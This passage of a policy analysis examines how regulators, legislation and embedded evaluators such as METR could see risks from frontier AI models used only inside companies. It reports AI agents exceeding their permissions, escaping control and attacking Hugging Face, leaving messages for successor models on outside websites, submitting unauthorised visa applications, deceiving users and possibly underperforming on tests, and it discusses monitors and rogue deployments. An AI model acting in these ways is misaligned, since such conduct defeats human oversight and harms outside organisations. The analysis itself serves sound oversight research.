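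The other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require reports only when specific events occur. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department when a model tried to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report dangerous new abilities, credible attempts to steal weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. No other rule or bill described so far requires developers to report a dangerous ability before anything has gone wrong.

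If the department had designated the model as covered, Moran's bill would have required OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access that its staff noticed in late May by about 2 June, 39 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The report would have been confidential, but the bill lets officials use reports to prevent threats to public safety, so they could have warned companies that host AI benchmarks.

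One clause may be too narrow because it would require developers to report a model that greatly speeds up AI research only if the model showed that ability "when unprompted". Researchers usually tell a model what to work on, so a company could argue that its most useful research assistant did not have to be reported.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft proposal that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. It relies on independent evaluators, whom the developers may pay. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, but its 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section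 Summary* (2026). Under Anthropic's wording, an evaluator who found the risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait five more weeks before the 72 hours even started.

Critics doubt that such reports would be reliable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Unreliable audits would matter more because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the evaluator a company picks is likely to be the government's only source of information from inside it.

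Hashim says the draft handles containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to critics that common national standards make sense for incident reporting and publishing test results. Both proposals would override state laws such as California's, so any weakness in the federal reporting rules would apply across the country. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its wording on state laws.

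### Regular reports or event triggers

Reports triggered by specific events avoid the gaps between quarterly reports, but they depend on the developer noticing the event and judging that it matters. Both research proposals use more than one method.

A simple calculation shows how much the combination depends on the developer's judgement. Suppose a company reports within 14 days when it recognises an important change, and otherwise leaves it for the next quarterly report, on average about 45 days later. If it recognises a share p of important changes, then:

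average delay in days ≈ 14p + 45(1 − p)

If a company recognises 90% of important changes, the average reporting delay is about 17 days. If it recognises 30%, the delay is about 36 days, not much shorter than with quarterly reports alone. These estimates are optimistic, since a quarterly report may leave out a change that the company thought unimportant.

Companies can unintentionally miss changes. Models may deliberately underperform on tests, and the best models score close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues recommend. They concede that "significant change" still needs a concrete definition. Delaney and colleagues give a clearer criterion, a failed safety case, but the company that wrote the case also decides when it has failed.

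Event reporting works best when the company cannot overlook the event. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' escape in July, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI had connected the wiki with the company. Moran's near-miss clause is useful because it extends reporting to cases that outsiders would never notice.

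### Confidential reports and other scanners

A confidential report can contain much more than a public one, but it informs only its recipients. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could opt in. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing. Neither proposal would directly inform the newsrooms and researchers who have found many of the known hazards.

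If a report is confidential, outsiders don't learn the facts in it and can't help look for related cases. An official who reads that agents are leaving messages on neglected websites may not know where else to look, while volunteers quickly found more affected sites after the wiki story. A confidential system therefore needs a way for officials to pass on a description of the hazard, even if they keep the company's name and methods secret.

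One compromise is to delay publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to public ones before telling everyone else. A delay protects commercial secrets until they are less valuable, but it also makes warnings less useful. If regulators had received a report on Mythos Preview on 10 March and published a summary 30 days later, the public would have read it on 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced the model. Any delay has to be much shorter than the usual release lag, or the public summary will give no advance notice.

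### Rivals, thieves and paperwork

Companies' strongest objection to reporting is that it could help competitors. A rise in the computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals might respond by speeding up their own AI research. They suggest publishing normalised figures, such as growth since the last report, and giving the raw numbers only to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. Normalised figures hide the size of the budget, but rivals would still see the rise that might prompt them to speed up, so it is safer to report this item to regulators alone.

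Security is a much stronger reason to withhold details of particular defences than to withhold the fact that a model exists, the date staff began using it or the number of incidents it caused. A list of what a monitor looks for would help a thief or a hostile state, and it might also help a misbehaving model that read the report in training or while working. Delaney and colleagues therefore tell developers to consider AI readers when deciding what to redact. Announcing an unusually strong model might attract thieves, but a capable intelligence service may well know about it already.

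The paperwork looks manageable for companies of this size. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a developer must list its internal models. After that, it can reuse its existing evaluations and safety cases. Delaney and colleagues match the length of a report to the size of the change and let developers cite recent tests instead of repeating them. The burden could still grow if models changed every week and each change needed its own assessment.

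The most serious objection is that companies will write reports to reassure their readers. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot verify much without access to the models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. This view is optimistic, particularly for confidential reports, which few people will compare with what happened. A company can also leave its readers uninformed without writing anything false, as OpenAI did with the footnote in its reply to Congress.

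Delaney and colleagues would require developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any of the recommended evidence. This would make it harder to omit bad news unnoticed, although a company could still choose a weak counterargument. To make honesty less risky, Moran's bill would bar governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that sent it. Officials could still act to prevent harm and prosecute on evidence they obtained elsewhere. But a regulator who learned of poor safeguards from a report could not use it to demand better ones unless there was a risk to national security or public safety.

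If companies reported standard figures, they would have less room to reassure readers with prose. Each quarter, every large developer could publish the date its best internal model entered wide use, how far that model outscored its best public one, and how many times its models had exceeded their permissions, grouped by severity. A company could still get these numbers wrong or define an incident too narrowly, so someone with inside access would have to check them. But the company could publish these figures without revealing how it trains its models or what its monitors look for.

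## What can governments see through testing and legal powers?

Someone with inside access has to check what companies report about their internal models, and governments are the obvious candidates. American and British officials already test some models before public release, and the European Commission can demand documents from developers and fine those that refuse. But officials usually get this access because a company is planning a release or something has already gone wrong.

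### Testing by agreement

The main American tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with it since 2024 under agreements they later updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

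CAISI looks for abilities and risks that matter to national security, and it can test a model before or after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of these versions are more informative than tests of the customer version because they show what a thief or a rogue employee could do with the model. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings.

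By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. This is the best evidence that government testing can reach models kept inside companies. However, NIST does not name the models, and the unreleased ones may have been only weeks from launch. Its description of the agreements mentions no requirement that developers tell CAISI when employees start using a model. Because the agreements are voluntary, developers also decide which models to submit and when.

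Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent, because no British law entitles it to access a model that a developer withholds. It can learn a lot about the models developers share, partly because it can test them with safety filters off.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another voluntary route. The review it set up covers only cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests behind that decision are classified.

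A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered by the order. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. Tech groups had threatened to challenge the compulsory reporting in President Biden's 2023 order, according to the news outlet NOTUS.

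Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. The release to partners can come weeks before the public one, so officials may see a model sooner than the reports suggest. Officials had once considered a 90-day review period, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to show the final version only to participating companies. So outsiders don't know its confidentiality rules or who the trusted partners are.

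### How voluntary the reviews are

Within weeks of the order, the administration went well beyond inviting companies to take part. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. In late June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 administration-approved customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request for this limit came out of talks with two White House offices.

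By July, both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who got early access to their cyber models. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A developer can legally refuse a review, but according to the Mondaq analysis, refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage the company's reputation.

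Officials gained a good deal of control over who outside a company could use its models, but they did not necessarily learn what the company itself was doing with them. On 26 June, OpenAI announced the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, restricted to customers the government had vetted. The same day, agents inside OpenAI began taking over one of the company's own servers. Fifteen days later, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in an internal OpenAI test.

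### Reviews tied to a release date

A review that starts a fixed time before release will miss any internal use before that. If the release lag is longer than the review period, then:

days of internal use before review = release lag − review period

Claude Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic for 42 days when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. If the June order had applied, and the announcement had counted as the release to partners, a full 30-day review would have begun on 8 March, after 12 days of internal use. A one-week review, which the order also allows, would have begun after 35 days. A 90-day period would have covered all 42 days.

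If a company never plans a release, the review period never starts. OpenAI never planned to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no review period started for it. OpenAI could have asked the government whether the prototype was a covered model, but the order did not require the company to ask.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, so officials may have seen it before the company cancelled the launch. But a test of hacking skill could easily have missed its dishonesty with users.

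Even a well-timed test examines a copy of the model in the government's own setting. It can show that a model is good at breaking into servers, but not that the company's agents have been leaving each other messages on a server. To learn that, officials need the company's monitoring records or reports from its staff.

Two later American initiatives come closer to covering what happens inside companies. One is the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and an audit helps officials only if they receive the results.

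In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their AI products and fix it at once. A State Department spokesman said the trigger was an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Unlike the June order, this instruction applies whether or not a company plans to release a model, but Congress has passed no general reporting law to back it up.

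### Powers that don't need consent

The European Commission has had the strongest formal powers since 2 August 2026, when it gained the right to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information by a set date. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require safeguards or order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

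The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access. This gives it an advantage over members of Congress, whose letter OpenAI could answer with a vague footnote. However, a model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal models.

The Commission has so far moved slowly. In October, about three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Formal proceedings may not open until January. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc, said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts that argument, it will need evidence about what the companies knew and did before any release.

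In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to both companies on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

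The FTC can obtain internal evidence about unreleased models, but only to investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. A model used only by employees has no consumers. A consumer case is easier to make if a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own records showed that they did not. A model secretly sabotaging safety research would be harder to fit into such a case, although it might be far more dangerous.

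Members of Congress have had less success. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The letter to OpenAI contained 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. OpenAI replied a week after the deadline. The signatories wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, but they were in the minority and needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

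A congressional subpoena for internal evidence could help outside scanners more than the other legal powers, because a committee can publish what it finds, while the FTC and the Commission usually keep the evidence in their investigations confidential. It could also leave a company less room to decide what is relevant. If a committee had demanded every record since May of OpenAI's agents writing to outside websites, OpenAI's response should have included the German wiki, even if the company thought it resembled incidents it had already disclosed. OpenAI could have fought the demand in court, and congressional staff would have needed help understanding the logs.

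| Route | What officials examine | When | Can the developer refuse? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Abilities relevant to national security, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Yes | Some unreleased models; no known duty to report internal use |
| June 2026 order | Cyber abilities of covered models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes, though it may be costly | Only if the developer volunteers |
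| British institute | Dangerous abilities, sometimes with filters off | When the developer gives access | Yes | Only if the developer volunteers |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself if necessary | On demand | Only at the risk of a fine | Disputed |
| FTC | Documents and testimony | During an investigation | Only by challenging the demand | Yes, if relevant to consumer protection |
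| Congressional subpoena | Records and sworn testimony | When a committee or the House agrees | Only by challenging the demand | Yes |

The three legal powers at the bottom of the table work best after somebody has found a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic received legal demands because their models had attacked other organisations.

### The cryptography findings

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American government early warning that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

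In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Other scanners therefore learned that a hazard existed but could do little to assess it or prepare, and they had to take the companies' word that it was not urgent.

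There are good reasons for secrecy here. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw in days, but replacing a cryptographic method can take years because it may be built into browsers, bank cards and industrial equipment worldwide. Attackers who learned of a weakness could exploit it in the meantime, and could decrypt messages they had recorded earlier. Even a vague description might help them, because they would learn which methods to attack with their own AI models.

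Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure in the December 2026 essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. Goldwasser opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

An episode from the 1970s supports both sides. While designing an American encryption standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attack, now known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Two academic cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it. The method stayed secret for a long time, but secrecy did not stop others from discovering it. Until it was published, designers of other ciphers did not know that they needed the same protection.

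AI will probably make such secrets much shorter-lived. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones in general ability. General ability is a rough guide to skill in cryptography, but a secret may now last months rather than decades. Those months are useful mainly if the people who have to replace the weak methods know about the problem.

That favours sharing the details, for a limited time, only with standards bodies and the maintainers of widely used software. The companies could also tell everyone else roughly how much computing power an attack would need and when they expected to publish more. Neither fact would help an attacker much, and other scanners could then judge how quickly to act.

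The NSA should not make these decisions alone, because its two jobs conflict. It protects American systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness that other countries have not fixed. Nothing public suggests that it is holding back the new findings for this purpose, but outsiders have no way to check.

### Staff, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Access is of limited use without people who can interpret what they see. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as director after four days, and Chris Fall had only recently taken over when CAISI signed the May agreements. Making tests compulsory would not solve the staffing problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI testing before release but let a developer release its model anyway if CAISI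 missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Security clearances let officials work with secret findings, but requiring them makes it harder to hire good testers. Checks can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who usually cannot get a clearance. Classification also limits whom officials can warn. The June order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a newsroom or a small software company would have no right to see them.

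Many results stay private even when they are not classified. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but outsiders know little about its tests of unreleased American models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks when the framework and the evaluations are both unpublished. Even a short notice of which dangerous abilities CAISI had found, without the model's name or the test questions, would help other scanners know what to prepare for.

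Governments also have interests in the companies they oversee. The June order encourages federal agencies to use AI for cyber defence, and Trump has suggested that the government could own a stake in leading AI companies. Officials who depend on a model, or whose government would profit from its success, have a reason to play down bad news about it.

Political disputes may also discourage companies from being open. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued. The FTC demanded testimony on the day the company was pitching its stock-market listing to investors, and Curi treats the FTC's focus on Anthropic as support for the company's warning of disproportionate scrutiny. The investigation may still be justified, since Anthropic's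 models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a company in that position may worry that officials will use a voluntary disclosure against it, and so tell them only what it has to.

Countries without a frontier developer have even less access. The EU has some leverage because the companies want to sell to its large market, but few other countries have similar leverage. Britain has skilled testers but relies on foreign companies' cooperation, which an American order could interrupt. The June ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly that could happen.

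When Axios asked whether foreign governments would count as trusted partners under the American framework, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply. A government that is not a partner may learn of a hazard only from the news, even when the affected website is in its own country.

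## What do independent evaluators inside companies add?

Some independent evaluators now have access that most governments lack. In October 2025, METR was checking a report Anthropic had written about its own models. A year later, six METR staff were working inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access to internal data, staff or systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

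### Checking Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's pilot report from the summer of 2025 assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

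For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples of test data. It interviewed key employees and asked, among other things, whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

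METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be doing misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it out, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Some of METR's criticism therefore improved the published report without appearing in the final review.

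METR also compared the public and private versions of the report and told readers that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred and had reasonable grounds for it. The only cuts that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. This gave outsiders some assurance that Anthropic had removed nothing alarming. But the reviewers had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and their methods would not have stopped a company determined to mislead them.

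### Reviews that relied on a public release

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and crude answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By the autumn, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

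METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. In a March review of a separate sabotage report on the same model, METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

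When only employees use a model, reviewers don't have the reassurance of a public track record. Most Anthropic staff had access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from late February, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not cover it. A reviewer of Mythos Preview in March would have had Anthropic's evidence and perhaps some private tests, but no record of how the model behaved with millions of outside users. Reviewers therefore need more evidence from inside the company for an internal model than for a released one.

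### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for how likely rogue deployments were, meaning AI agents running inside a company but outside its control. METR tested internal models and could read their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied private evidence. They could decide which of that evidence METR published, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's summary.

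METR's six main findings covered means, motive and opportunity, the same categories that Delaney and colleagues proposed for companies' own reports. Outside testers have found gaps in companies' monitoring of their own agents, though METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that Anthropic's monitors would have been very hard for models of the time to defeat.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the exercise for METR, describes how restrictive it was in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious link to misalignment. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies replied that theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff checked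 the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could see it.

This seriously limits horizon scanning, because a questionnaire works best for hazards that the questioner already suspects. In March 2026, METR would have needed unusual foresight to ask whether agents were posting on neglected wikis.

The process was also slow. METR assessed the companies as they stood between 16 February and 16 March but published its report on 19 May, 64 days later. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview widely during the assessment period and announced it 42 days before the report came out. Companies could also withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether another developer did.

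### What the public version of Anthropic's August report left out

In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

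The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to derive a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator, so it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

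The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate of a 1.97-times speed-up, but equally consistent with a speed-up of 1.3 times. In six months, a company would make as much progress as it used to make in 11.8 months at the first rate, or in 7.8 months at the second. An outsider trying to estimate when the next dangerous ability might appear would want to know which figure was closer to the truth.

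Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when its models' overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must also plausibly be the cause, rather than something like extra computing power.

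METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold can be crossed while the immediate danger is still low, because it is meant to leave time to prepare.

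METR published the review on 5 November, 83 days after Benzinga's article about the public report. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already met it. However, Brinsa points out that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

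Outsiders learned that the private report was less reassuring than the public one only because an evaluator had read both. They still found out late, and METR could not publish most of the evidence that had most influenced its related assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

METR had recently worked under much weaker terms. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal text, and the company could veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, a veto makes published reviews less informative, because readers cannot know whether the company blocked any others.

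*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) sets out the new terms for METR. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not veto METR's findings. But it could require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

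Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

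| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company equipment and workspace; nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Embedded access for the work agreed with each assessor |
| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Payment | METR took none for its work from August to October, but used Anthropic's models free | METR took none for its summer investigation, but used OpenAI's models free |
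| Veto over publication | No | No; assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication delays | None reported | OpenAI can request them |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, which may notice different things. For example, a specialist in models' internal workings could find a hidden goal that someone reviewing documents and logs would miss. But the agreed scope of an investigation can exclude the most important evidence. METR's summer investigation at OpenAI covered only two weeks, so it missed the German wiki.

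Delays could also use up most of the warning time. Suppose a company releases a model 42 days after its staff start using it widely. An evaluator finds a hazard after a week, and the company asks for a 30-day delay. The public would then hear of the hazard only five days before release.

How much of its reasoning METR can publish depends on what Anthropic considers a "narrow" redaction. In the acceleration assessment, which METR finished two weeks after the October announcement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information and did so extensively. If it applies the same standard to later reports, ending the veto will let METR always publish its verdict, but often without the reasons for it.

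Free use of models can also compromise an evaluator's independence, though less than a fee would. Anthropic's own criteria say evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR states on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that came to rely on free models for its everyday work would risk losing them in a dispute with the company that supplied them.

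### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

METR wants evaluators to report to the public, not only to the companies they examine. In October 2026 it published *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. The proposal continues work that began with the Anthropic pilot. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report*, the pilot inspired METR to extend risk assessment across the industry. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argued for assessing whole companies periodically. Because these assessments don't depend on a launch date, they can cover models that a company never intends to release.

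METR also published its approach to transparency in October, which includes the right to tell readers when its findings depend on redacted evidence. METR used this right in the acceleration assessment.

GovAI has proposed that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would start by assessing how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models are aligned. They would also have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. Without one, a hazard found the day after a report could stay private for three months.

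Evaluators disagree somewhat about what their job should be. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

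Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers most of the companies' current claims too vague to verify. Good scores on alignment tests, for example, may show only that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. There is also no accepted way yet to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as possible.

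If evaluators had to show how they reached their conclusions, companies could learn more from each other's safety work. They mostly learn about it from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail to copy, and legal and commercial obstacles make it hard to share the details privately. Outside scientists could also help set safety standards. They would suffer from a loss of control over AI like everyone else, but unlike company employees they gain little from faster progress, so they might choose a different balance between speed and safety. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hide that it had hired a friendly or incompetent one.

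Horizon scanners would also benefit, because published evidence, unlike a bare verdict that the risk is low, gives them something specific to search for.

Checking broad claims can also lead to unexpected discoveries. Suppose OpenAI had claimed that its research agents could not write to public websites. An evaluator trying to disprove this might have found the German wiki. Testing a narrower claim, that the agents could not damage OpenAI's own servers, would not have led the evaluator to it. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer narrow claims, so evaluators also need the freedom to investigate things that no claim mentions.

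METR came closest to Cotra's standard in its report on the Hugging Face attack. It published a methods appendix, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as Cotra can. The acceleration assessment, published ten weeks later, fell far short of this. The two differ mostly because of their subjects, since details of how agents misbehaved can help other companies prevent the same thing without helping them speed up their research.

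### Can readers trust redacted findings?

Cotra accepts that readers will usually have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw. The aim is for readers not to have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions as well. When a company removes the main evidence, readers have to trust that judgement too.

A second reader could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the hidden evidence, and whether Anthropic had good reason to hide it. That reader could be a congressional committee. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. Another evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR could do the check with less publicity, although a company might not agree.

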